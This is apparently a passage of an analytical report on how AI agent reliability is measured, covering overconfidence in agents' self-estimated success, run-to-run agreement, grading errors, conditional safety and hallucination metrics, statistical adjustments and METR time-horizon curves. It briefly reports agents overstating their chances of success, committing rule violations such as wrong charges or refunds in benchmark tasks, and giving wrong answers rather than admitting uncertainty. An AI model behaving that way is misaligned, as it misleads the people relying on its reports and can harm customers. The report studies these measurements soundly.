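Most of these studies use single questions. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require substantial changes to existing software. A second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success before, during or after the attempt. It could read the code but not run it.

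The table shows the estimates made after the attempt. In "review", the agent was asked whether the proposed change was correct, and in "find bugs", it was told to look for problems first. The skill scores were calculated for this report from the published Brier scores.

| Model | Success rate | Prompt | Average overconfidence | ECE | Brier skill score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | Review | 39 points | 0.42 | −0.8 | 0.58 |
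| | | Find bugs | 26 points | 0.30 | −0.4 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | Review | 55 points | 0.66 | −2.8 | 0.51 |
| | | Find bugs | 40 points | 0.53 | −2.0 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | Review | 34 points | 0.37 | −0.8 | 0.55 |
| | | Find bugs | 20 points | 0.24 | −0.3 | 0.64 |

Every skill score is negative, so predicting each model's average success rate for every task would have scored better than all of these estimates. ECE is close to average overconfidence in most rows, as expected for agents that nearly always overestimate their chance of success.

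Kaddour and colleagues examined why prompting the models to look for bugs improved calibration for all three. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered confidence by about the same amount on successes (0.11) and failures (0.12), which made its estimates more pessimistic but no more informative. Rescaling the original ratings with a fitted curve also adds no information, yet it improved calibration far more, to an ECE of 0.01. For the other two models, confidence fell more on failures than on successes, which would be a real improvement, but they had so few successes that the difference could be due to chance.

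Claude Opus 4.5's estimates during the attempt show this even more clearly. Between a quarter and half of the way through, its average estimate fell from 58% to 37%, closer to its true success rate of 27%, and ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.19. Judged by calibration alone, the model would appear to have improved, even though AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52 over the same stretch, almost to the level of guessing.

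*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found widespread overconfidence. It asked models to update their estimates after every tool call on software tasks. As they worked, most OpenAI models became slightly better at telling success from failure, while Claude models became worse at it and more overconfident. In the other study, Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident. This difference may be because the working model rated itself in the 2025 paper, while a separate agent inspected its partial work in the other study.

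Kaddour and colleagues found that, for all three models, estimates made before any work began distinguished successes from failures slightly better than estimates made when reviewing the finished change. The gaps were 0.02 to 0.09 in AUROC, and none was significant. If the pattern holds, a plausible-looking solution may distract the reviewing agent from how hard the task was. Agents in the Princeton study report confidence only at the end, so the study may not capture the best signal they can give.

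### Agreement between runs as a confidence signal

An evaluator can also run the agent several times and treat agreement between its answers as high confidence, ignoring what the agent says about itself. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested this on 200 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages. Four models with three simple tools answered each question ten times.

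On a subset of 100 questions with five runs each, Mehta compared agreement with ratings from 0 to 100:

| Model | AUROC of agreement between runs | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Combining the two signals was no better than using agreement alone. For these three models, accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised accuracy from 74–82% to about 88%, with coverage of 54–62%. For the fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose by only about one point. The method also triples the cost.

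Part of the relation between agreement and correctness comes from task difficulty, since agents disagree and fail more on hard questions. After adjusting for how often all four models got a question right, Mehta still found the relation for three of them, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The role of difficulty matters to anyone who wants to credit the agent with self-knowledge, but it hardly matters to a deployer, because a warning about hard questions is useful whatever its cause.

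Unlike stated confidence, agreement can't detect an error that the agent repeats every time. Agents made such errors on between 5.5% and 10% of questions. These errors made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures but only 25% of Llama's, and agreement was correspondingly less informative for Claude. An agent that always gives the same answer to each question, right or wrong, would have an AUROC of 0.5. Making an agent more consistent can therefore make this kind of predictability worse.

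The results may not carry over to longer tasks, because short factual answers are easy to compare, whereas two correct software changes rarely look the same. Mehta ran the models on 50 software tasks, but measured only how much their behaviour varied, not whether agreement predicted success.

### Wrong answer keys look like overconfidence

All these metrics depend on the benchmark grading runs correctly. When an answer key is wrong, an agent can solve the task, report high confidence and still be marked as failing. Of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, 24 were faulty. If those 24 had rejected every correct solution, an agent with a true success rate of 80% and a stated confidence of 80% would have had a measured accuracy of 42% and a calibration score of 0.62 instead of 1.

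Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full task set with results on the 26 sound tasks. Removing the faulty tasks improved predictability for almost every agent, especially calibration. Accuracy also rose considerably, and higher accuracy alone raises an overconfident agent's calibration score. Consistency didn't reliably improve, probably because a wrong answer key can cause an agent to fail all five runs, which counts as perfect agreement.

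Wrongly rejecting correct solutions distorts the scores of the best agents most, because they have the most correct solutions to reject. If a benchmark rejects 20% of correct solutions at random, it adds 16 points of apparent overconfidence to an agent with 80% accuracy and 6 points to one with 30%. These errors also lower measured discrimination. If an agent has 95% accuracy and a true AUROC of 0.80, and the benchmark rejects only 5% of its correct solutions, nearly half of the recorded failures are grading errors and the measured AUROC is about 0.65.

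Grading errors can create a false correlation with accuracy. Earlier versions of Cacioli's paper reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence, with a perfect inverse ranking across the four models. But the automatic grader missed correct answers inside longer sentences, and had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After a partial repair, the rank correlation weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on one set of questions and disappeared on the other. Mehta found the same kind of fault on a smaller scale. About 30% of the consistent "errors" on hard questions were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

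Evaluators can quickly find many wrongly rejected solutions by reading the failures with the highest confidence first. These solutions have the same confidence ratings as other successes, so if the ratings distinguish successes from failures at all, grading errors will be most common near the top of that list.

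## Does it help to score only the successes, or only the failures?

Evaluators can also try to keep accuracy out of a metric by conditioning, which means computing the metric only on runs with a particular result. For example, they can compare an agent's successful runs only with each other and leave out its failures. The harm severity score of Rabanser and colleagues likewise covers only tasks with a violation. Conditioning removes the number of successes or violations from the score, but an agent's ability still determines which tasks the remaining runs come from, and that can change the score.

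### How alike are successful runs?

The Princeton study's two trajectory metrics compare the actions an agent takes in repeated runs of a task. Suppose an agent solves the same research question three times:

- Run 1: search, read, search, read
- Run 2: search, search, read, read
- Run 3: search, read, calculate, read

The sequence metric uses the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another. The score is one minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer sequence, which is four actions in both comparisons here. Turning run 1 into run 3 takes one replacement, for a score of 0.75. Turning run 1 into run 2 takes two, for a score of 0.50.

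The distribution metric ignores order and compares how often each run uses each kind of action. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which takes four steps to compute for runs 1 and 3:

1. Write each run as its shares of search, read and calculate. Run 1 is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and run 3 is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25).
2. Average the two, which gives (0.375, 0.5, 0.125).
3. For each run, divide every share by the average share, take the base-2 logarithm, multiply by the run's own share and add up the results. A share of zero adds nothing. The totals are 0.208 for run 1 and 0.104 for run 3.
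4. Average the two totals. The divergence is 0.156, on a scale from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no kind of action in common).

The published paper subtracts this number from one, but Princeton University's *Methodology* page takes its square root first.

| Runs compared | Distribution score (paper) | Distribution score (methodology page) | Sequence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
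| 1 and 3 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Rabanser and colleagues report that agents score substantially higher on distribution than on sequence, and conclude that agents reliably choose similar actions but vary the order. Runs 1 and 2 fit that description. But for runs 1 and 3, the distribution score is higher than the sequence score under one formula and lower under the other, so part of the reported gap may come from the choice of scale.

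The methodology page compares only successful runs, on the grounds that failed runs may vary for unrelated reasons, but the formula in the paper averages over all pairs of runs. Using only successes leaves very little data on weak agents. Five runs of a task form ten pairs. On average, both runs succeed in 8.1 of those pairs if the agent has a 90% chance of success, but in only 0.4 if it has a 20% chance.

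Agents with similar success rates can take very different paths. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports three runs of each of 161 questions about scientific images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 60% of the questions correctly in all three runs and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls. On a question about a protein's weight, GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns of measurement to reach the same answer, and Grok 4.7 took 27 and got it wrong.

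### How steady are the costs?

To compute resource consistency, the evaluator finds the coefficient of variation for each quantity, such as cost or time, by dividing its standard deviation across runs of a task by its mean. The score is e raised to the negative of the average coefficient, so perfectly steady use scores 1.

Suppose four runs of a task cost 10 cents each and a fifth costs 60. The mean and standard deviation are both 20 cents, so the coefficient of variation is 1 and the score is 0.37. If the expensive run was a failure in which the agent kept repeating the same steps, leaving it out raises the score to a perfect 1.

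It therefore matters a great deal whether failed runs count, and the Princeton documents contradict each other on this as well. The paper's appendix says that the metric includes only successful runs, to keep variation in cost separate from failure. The methodology page says that it includes runs whether or not they succeed. Someone planning a budget needs the second version, since failed runs cost money too. The first is better for separating reliability from accuracy, but it can leave out the expensive failures that push spending over budget.

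The methodology page also lists errors among the resources, which causes a problem under either version. An agent that makes one error in five runs has a coefficient of 2 for errors, while one that makes five errors in every run has a coefficient of 0, so the agent that rarely makes errors gets the worse score. If more accurate agents make fewer errors, this part of the metric will tend to penalise them.

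### Do agents with steadier paths succeed more often?

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models at temperature 1, ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email, for 1,140 runs in total. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

Tool-sequence similarity, which uses the same edit-distance formula as the Princeton sequence metric, averaged 0.87. Argument consistency, the share of tool inputs that two runs had in common, averaged only 0.69. For instance, two runs might both search the inbox and then create a calendar event, but use different search terms.

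Yagubyan then compared these scores with whether the runs succeeded. When a model's tool sequences on a task had a similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% otherwise. The correlation between sequence similarity and success was modest (0.32). Argument consistency was not significantly correlated with success (0.12). Yagubyan concludes that comparing tool sequences can give warning of failure without an answer key, and recommends checking the first two calls, where 60% of the differences between runs begin.

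Both scores include failed runs, and part of their link with success is mathematical coupling. A run counted as correct only if the agent used every required tool. A run that skipped one therefore failed, and its tool sequence also differed from those of runs that used it. Task type may also contribute. Tool-sequence similarity was 0.79 on vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" and 0.89 on clearly specified tasks.

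The warning is still just as useful to a deployer, but the result can't show whether consistent agents succeed more often for any reason other than this coupling. Comparing only correct runs would remove the coupling, because all of those runs used the required tools.

### How bad are the violations, and how frequent?

The Princeton safety metrics measure the severity of rule violations separately from their frequency. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. For harm severity, a judge model rates each violation as low (weight 0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). The evaluators take the worst violation in each task, average the weights over only the tasks with violations, and subtract the result from one, so a higher score means milder harm. The combined safety score is one minus the product of the frequency of violations and their average weight.

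Each agent in the next table attempts 100 tasks:

| Agent | Tasks with a low violation | Tasks with a high violation | Compliance | Harm severity | Combined safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| A, after an update | 4 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

Conditioning works as intended for agents A and B. B breaks rules a quarter as often as A, but its violations are just as serious, so the two have the same severity score. The last row shows a drawback: the update eliminates 12 minor violations and introduces no new ones, yet the severity score falls from 0.60 to 0.38 because serious violations now make up half of the total. A company that set a minimum severity score for deployment could reject the safer version.

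The scale also has a gap between 0.75 and 1. An agent with a single minor violation scores 0.75, and according to the methodology page, an agent with none scores 1. If better agents more often have no violations, their severity scores will jump to 1 without any violation having become milder. Rabanser and colleagues report that severity scores are generally high, but some of those scores could reflect an absence of violations.

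Compliance is more directly linked to accuracy. The most common violation on τ-bench is a wrong charge or refund, which will usually leave the database in the wrong state and so fail the run. An agent that gets better at arithmetic will therefore score higher on both accuracy and compliance, even if it checks customers' identities no more carefully than before. This may explain part of the marked fall in violations among recent models.

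Severity scores often depend on a handful of cases. An agent that commits six violations, all minor, scores 0.75. If the judge had rated one of them high-severity, the score would be 0.63.

The judge's errors also affect safe agents the most. Suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 tasks, and each agent's real violations have an average weight of 0.6. Suppose also that the judge wrongly reports a minor violation in 2% of the tasks without a real one. The first agent has real violations in 200 tasks and gets 16 false ones, which raises its severity score from 0.40 to 0.43. The second has real violations in 10 tasks and gets about 20 false ones, which raises its score from 0.40 to 0.63. The second agent's violations now look much milder than the first's, although the real ones are equally serious. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a judge model brings its own reliability problems, and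 plan to develop metrics that people have checked or that need no judge.

### Wrong answers among missed questions

Question-answering benchmarks apply conditioning to failures. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a set of 6,000 difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without tools, and the instructions tell them that it's better to admit not knowing than to get an answer wrong. A grading model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate then covers only the questions that a model didn't get right:

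**hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)**

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 100 wrong and declines the other 300. Its accuracy is 60%, and its hallucination rate is 25% (100 of the 400 questions it did not answer correctly). If the evaluators remove 200 questions that it answered correctly, accuracy falls to 50%, and the benchmark's net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, falls from 50 to 37.5. The hallucination rate stays at 25%, which is an advantage over measures that depend on how many easy questions a benchmark contains.

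At the benchmark's launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had 39% accuracy, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Jackson and colleagues also found that larger models were more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. According to the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Anthropic models had the three lowest rates. This suggests that the rate depends partly on how a developer trains its models to handle uncertainty.

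In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones, which lowered net scores by two points on average. Its leaderboard for the new set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model and Gemini 4 Carbon as having the best net score. Figures marked with an asterisk are this report's calculations from the other two in the row.

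| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 46 | 69%* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59%* | 54 | 11% |

The more accurate model gives a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions it doesn't get right, and the other model to about one in nine. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a low hallucination rate, though a few leading models are too small a sample to establish how the two are related in general. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 4%.

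A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero, so the metric fails the useless-agent test. On the earlier question set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists the small model MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, 1%. A model can get a rate that low by almost never guessing, however little it knows.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns something. Suppose the model with 600 correct answers learns the answers to 200 of the 300 questions it used to decline. It still gets 100 questions wrong, but the number it declines or gets wrong falls from 400 to 200, so its rate doubles from 25% to 50%.

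### Identical behaviour, different scores

A selection effect weakens all these conditional scores. Stronger agents succeed on harder tasks, and the tasks they still fail differ from those that weaker agents fail. In the next example, two models face 300 questions and respond in the same way to every question that both get right or both miss.

| Questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
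| 100 easy | All correct | All correct |
| 100 medium | 20 wrong, 80 declined | All correct |
| 100 hard | 80 wrong, 20 declined | 80 wrong, 20 declined |
| Accuracy | 33% | 67% |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 80% |

The stronger model seems more inclined to guess only because it no longer misses the medium questions, on which the weaker model is cautious. The bias reverses if models tend to guess on medium questions and recognise that the hard ones are beyond them. Swapping the two patterns in this way gives the weaker model a rate of 50% and the stronger one 20%.

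The same thing happens with successes. Suppose two agents both solve ten short tasks, each with a sequence score of 0.9. One of them also solves ten long tasks, which allow many more routes, and scores 0.5 on each. This stronger agent averages 0.7 and the weaker one averages 0.9, although they are equally consistent on the tasks they both solve.

In the Princeton results on GAIA, resource consistency got worse on harder tasks for most models, and Gemini models and many Claude models took noticeably more actions on those tasks. If only successful runs count, a model that solves more of the hard tasks will tend to score lower. This may partly explain why smaller models often score at least as well as larger ones on path and resource consistency, since the smaller ones may succeed mainly on tasks with one obvious solution.

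### Comparing only shared tasks

Evaluators can reduce the selection effect by comparing two agents only on tasks that both solved, or only on tasks that both failed if the score is based on failures. In the examples above, both models then have a hallucination rate of 80%, and both agents have a sequence score of 0.9.

A benchmark with thousands of questions can discard many of them and still have enough left, but agent benchmarks are much smaller. A path comparison needs at least two successful runs of the same task. With five runs per task, an agent with a 20% chance of success on each of the 26 τ-bench tasks would meet that requirement on only about seven of them. Comparing all 15 agents on the tasks that every one of them solved would leave even fewer.

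Shared successes also come mostly from easy tasks and shared failures from hard ones, so the comparison doesn't measure how the stronger agent behaves on tasks that only it can solve. Because each pair of agents has its own set of shared tasks, the results may not form a ranking. Agent A can be more consistent than B, B more consistent than C, and C more consistent than A.

Even when agents attempt the same task, their successful runs may be unusual. Suppose a weaker agent solves a research question only when it happens to open the right website first, which it does in two runs out of five. A stronger agent can start anywhere and solves the question all five times. The weaker agent's two successful runs look almost identical, while the stronger agent's five differ, so the weaker agent gets the better path score even though it usually fails the task.

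## Can accuracy be removed afterwards by statistical adjustment?

Evaluators can also leave a metric as it is and adjust the comparison, by checking whether an agent is more reliable than others with similar accuracy. Effective robustness does this by measuring the distance from a fitted trend line, and the same method works for any metric.

### Residuals from a fitted line

To calculate residuals, an evaluator fits a line that predicts each agent's reliability score from its accuracy. An agent's residual is its actual score minus the predicted one. Here are five invented agents:

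| Agent | Accuracy | Reliability score | Predicted score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| B | 50% | 0.65 | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| C | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| D | 70% | 0.55 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| E | 80% | 0.75 | 0.70 | +0.05 |

E has the highest score, but B ranks first after the adjustment because its score exceeds its predicted score by more. An evaluator can also adjust for a general capability score instead of accuracy. That score comes from other benchmarks, so a lucky set of runs can't affect both it and the reliability metric.

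Each residual depends on the other agents in the sample. If E had scored 0.55 instead of 0.75, the line would be almost flat and D's residual would shrink from −0.10 to −0.02, even though D had not changed. The problem is worse when agents come from the same developer, because they share training methods and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated agents. The 15 agents in the Princeton study come from only three developers. If one developer trains its models to be both more accurate and better calibrated, the line will partly reflect that company's choices.

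A straight line may also be the wrong shape, as it is for the U-shaped relation between outcome consistency and accuracy. If five agents with accuracies of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% all had the lowest consistency possible at their accuracy, the best-fitting straight line would be flat, and their residuals would still range from −0.32 to +0.32. A curve would fit better, but fitting one reliably requires more agents.

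Noise in the accuracy estimates makes the fitted line too flat. If agents' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and the sampling error has a standard deviation of 8, the fitted slope will average about 78% of the true slope (15² / (15² + 8²)). About a fifth of accuracy's effect then stays in the residuals, so the more accurate agents keep an undeserved advantage.

Even a perfectly estimated line removes too much, because it also removes real differences in reliability. In the table, the predicted score rises by 0.05 for every ten points of accuracy. Perhaps 0.02 of that comes from the formula and 0.03 from better agents being more reliable. Taking the residual removes the full 0.05, but a company choosing an agent would want to keep the 0.03. If evaluators know what the formula contributes, they can subtract only that. For outcome consistency, the contribution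 is (2P − 1)², the score of an agent with the same success rate P on every task. Subtracting it requires no fitted line or data from other agents.

### Partial correlation

Partial correlation measures how closely two metrics are related once accuracy has been taken out of both. Suppose calibration and robustness each correlate at 0.7 with accuracy and at 0.6 with each other. Their partial correlation is

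**(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.22**

Accuracy therefore accounts for most of the relation between them. A calculation like this could answer the PREreview reviewer's question of whether the Princeton study's overall score counts the same thing twice. But with 15 agents, the 95% interval around 0.22 would run from about −0.35 to 0.67.

Noisy accuracy estimates can also create a partial correlation where none exists. Suppose two metrics each correlate at 0.8 with true accuracy and have nothing else in common, so they correlate at 0.64 with each other. Adjusting for true accuracy would reduce that correlation to zero. Adjusting for accuracy measured with the noise in the earlier example leaves a correlation of 0.28, which someone could mistake for a separate reliability factor.

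A correlation, partial or otherwise, does not measure how much a metric changes. A score could correlate at 0.9 with accuracy and still rise by only two points between the weakest agent and the strongest. Ren and colleagues therefore consider a safety benchmark most open to safetywashing when its score both correlates highly with capability and rises steeply with it.

### Agents with similar accuracy

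Comparing only agents with about the same accuracy avoids any assumption about the shape of the relation between accuracy and reliability. The most convincing evidence in the AgentPerturb results came from such a comparison, in which two models with 64.0% accuracy reacted very differently to changed conditions. Models can also be matched on general capability. In a list of capability scores from Ren and colleagues that runs from −7.56 to 4.85, Llama-3 8B Instruct has 1.10, Mistral 7B Instruct 0.72 and Falcon 40B Instruct 0.54, although three different developers built them and Falcon is about five times the size of the others.

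Matching agents on accuracy can also help measure progress over time. If a small new model and a large old one are equally accurate, the difference in their reliability shows what newer training has added apart from accuracy. But the most accurate agents, which deployers most want to know about, usually have no match among older ones.

Two agents can also have the same measured accuracy by luck. If one has a true accuracy of 55% and the other 65%, and both score 60%, new runs will probably reveal the difference. Agents with equal accuracy may also solve different tasks, and an agent that solves longer ones will encounter more faults in a robustness test.

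### One model for every run

The three adjustments above reduce each agent to its accuracy and its reliability score. A mixed-effects model uses the result of every run instead:

**log-odds of success = agent's ability − task's difficulty + interaction**

The interaction is how much better or worse the agent does on that task than its ability and the task's difficulty would predict. The model treats the tasks as a sample from a larger population and estimates how widely their difficulties vary. Exam designers use closely related models, called item response models, to separate student ability from question difficulty.

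Consistency is then measured as the spread of an agent's log-odds of success across tasks. Unlike the intraclass correlation (ICC), this spread doesn't change when the agent's odds of success rise by the same factor on every task.

To measure robustness, the evaluator adds a term for how much the changed conditions lower each agent's log-odds of success. The model compares results on the same task under the original and changed conditions, so the mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't distort the estimate as it can when evaluators compare overall accuracy. The model also allows ability and reliability to be related, which residuals don't, so the estimates can show whether better agents are more robust.

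*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, recommends this approach and applies it to 22 language models on three question-answering benchmarks. NIST's summary, *New Report*, gives an example with two sets of questions, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each set. The models were more consistent from run to run on individual table questions, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. Since accuracy was about equal on the two sets, it can't explain the difference.

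That example compares sets of questions, but the same breakdown works for agents. Researchers at Princeton University asked for it in their comment to NIST, because it shows whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones.

The main weakness is that log-odds near the extremes are hard to estimate from a few runs. An agent that passes a task five times out of five could have a true success rate of 99.9%, but an agent with a rate of 60% would also pass all five 8% of the time. The log-odds are 6.9 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. If an agent passes or fails most tasks every time, the estimated spread depends heavily on the distribution of difficulties the evaluator assumes. NIST acknowledges that these models need more assumptions than simple averages do, and notes that evaluators can check some of those assumptions against the data.

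Evaluators also cannot safely replace the estimated difficulties with human judgements. For the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models.

### METR's task-length curves

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a human measure of difficulty that is easier to interpret: the time a skilled person needs for the task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

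**log-odds of success = β × log₂(h / t)**

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The slope β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. Success at 80% requires log-odds of 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. With a slope of 0.5, that is 2.8 doublings, or a factor of 6.8.

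The horizon appears at first to measure capability, and the slope reliability. A model's horizon can double while its slope stays the same, and two models with the same 50% horizon can have very different 80% horizons.

However, the slope doesn't measure whether a model gets the same result when it repeats a task. A model that succeeds in half of its runs on two-hour tasks might always solve the same half of the tasks or have a 50% chance on each, and the curve would be the same. GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes, falls between the two. METR found that it always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

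Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. If a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be unanimous, but 83% were. Their item response model allows for this with a term for agreement between runs, but the term has one value for all 26 AI models, so it can't show which of them are more consistent.

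### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve that would make the slope redundant. A long task consists of many steps, and failing at any one of them can ruin the attempt. If an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute of human work, then

**success rate = 0.5^(t / h)**

An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. These ratios would be the same for every agent, so a single number, the half-life, would describe both capability and reliability. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 32% given the noise.

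Hamilton (2026) tested this with a Weibull curve, which raises t / h to a power κ (kappa) so that the risk can change with task length. Ord's version is the case κ = 1, and lower values mean that the risk per minute falls as tasks get longer. Every model had a κ below 1. The leading models were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, while the people who attempted the same tasks had about 0.37. More capable models had much lower failure rates overall, but κ showed no relation to model size.

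In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that the risk is probably not constant, and added that most models' κ values are close to 0.6 and have changed little over the years. By this report's calculation, a κ of 0.6 puts the 80% horizon at 15% of the 50% horizon. If κ has stayed near 0.6, models have become more dependable on tasks of a given length only because their whole curve has moved towards longer tasks.

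Hamilton suggests that people have a lower κ because they are better at correcting their mistakes. Ord's 2025 paper had already described another possible cause: some tasks are riskier per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a 1% risk of failure per minute on half of its tasks and a 10% risk on the other half. It succeeds on 63% of ten-minute tasks. If the risk were the same on every task, that would imply 6% success on one-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds on 27% because it still solves many of the less risky ones. The overall risk per minute therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task. So κ may partly reflect METR's choice of tasks. The human κ is also harder to interpret because it pools people of different ability.

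We also can't tell from the data which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic curve for the other seven. The two curves nearly agree between 20% and 80% success but diverge outside that range. Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one, which leaves the horizon at the reliability that much useful work requires "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, and those tasks would have to be very short.

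### Has the slope changed?

There is little sign of a steady change. In METR's original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. A comment on *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an analysis of METR's curves, lists the ratio for individual models:

| Model | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 3.5 |
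| GPT-4 | 5.5 |
| o1 | 6.8 |
| o3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5.4 |
| Grok 4 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.6 |

The post's author replied that OpenAI's models do show a statistically significant trend towards flatter slopes, but conceded that it is noisy. Across all developers, the trend became significant only once Claude Opus 4.5 was added.

The post treats flatter slopes as progress because they bring models closer to the human curve. Claude Opus 4.5 has a slope of 0.40, compared with 0.38 for people and 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But for a given 50% horizon, a flatter slope means more successes on long tasks and more failures on short ones, so someone who delegates only short tasks would prefer the steeper curve. Neither a flatter nor a steeper slope is better for everyone, which is a serious drawback in a reliability metric.

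The slope is also hard to estimate. METR (2026) tested how well different curves predicted results on held-out tasks, and a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models did best. Nguyen and Fithian likewise found that a shared slope did better than separate ones on 11 of 12 measures. These results mean that the differences between estimated slopes are mostly too noisy to be useful, although the true slopes may still differ.

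Failures on very short tasks have a particularly large effect on the fitted curve. In one check, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper. Turning failures into successes lowered the model's capability estimate, so in practice the fit doesn't separate capability from reliability.

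Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and for some tasks it has only a researcher's estimate. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals around models' horizons widened by 14%. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend in capability is much more certain than any one model's horizon.

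The meaning of an 80% horizon depends on how the analysis treats difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted an item response model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. For one leading AI model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, it put the 80% horizon at around 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for a task picked at random, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes. In the discussion below the post, METR researchers agreed that the random task is the right target, but a statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician thought the post's model had probably treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

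The slope can also change with capability for a reason unrelated to reliability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI models, but outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. When a model's 50% and 80% horizons lie on either side of this range, the gap between them will be unusually wide, and it will narrow again as the model improves, even if the model is no more reliable.

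METR's newest results come from different tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on work relevant to AI research. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set, and more open-ended tasks, on which models are weaker. The longer tasks should help to estimate the far end of the curve, since METR considered horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the earlier set. But difficulty may rise with length differently among the new tasks, so a different slope would not show that models' reliability had changed.

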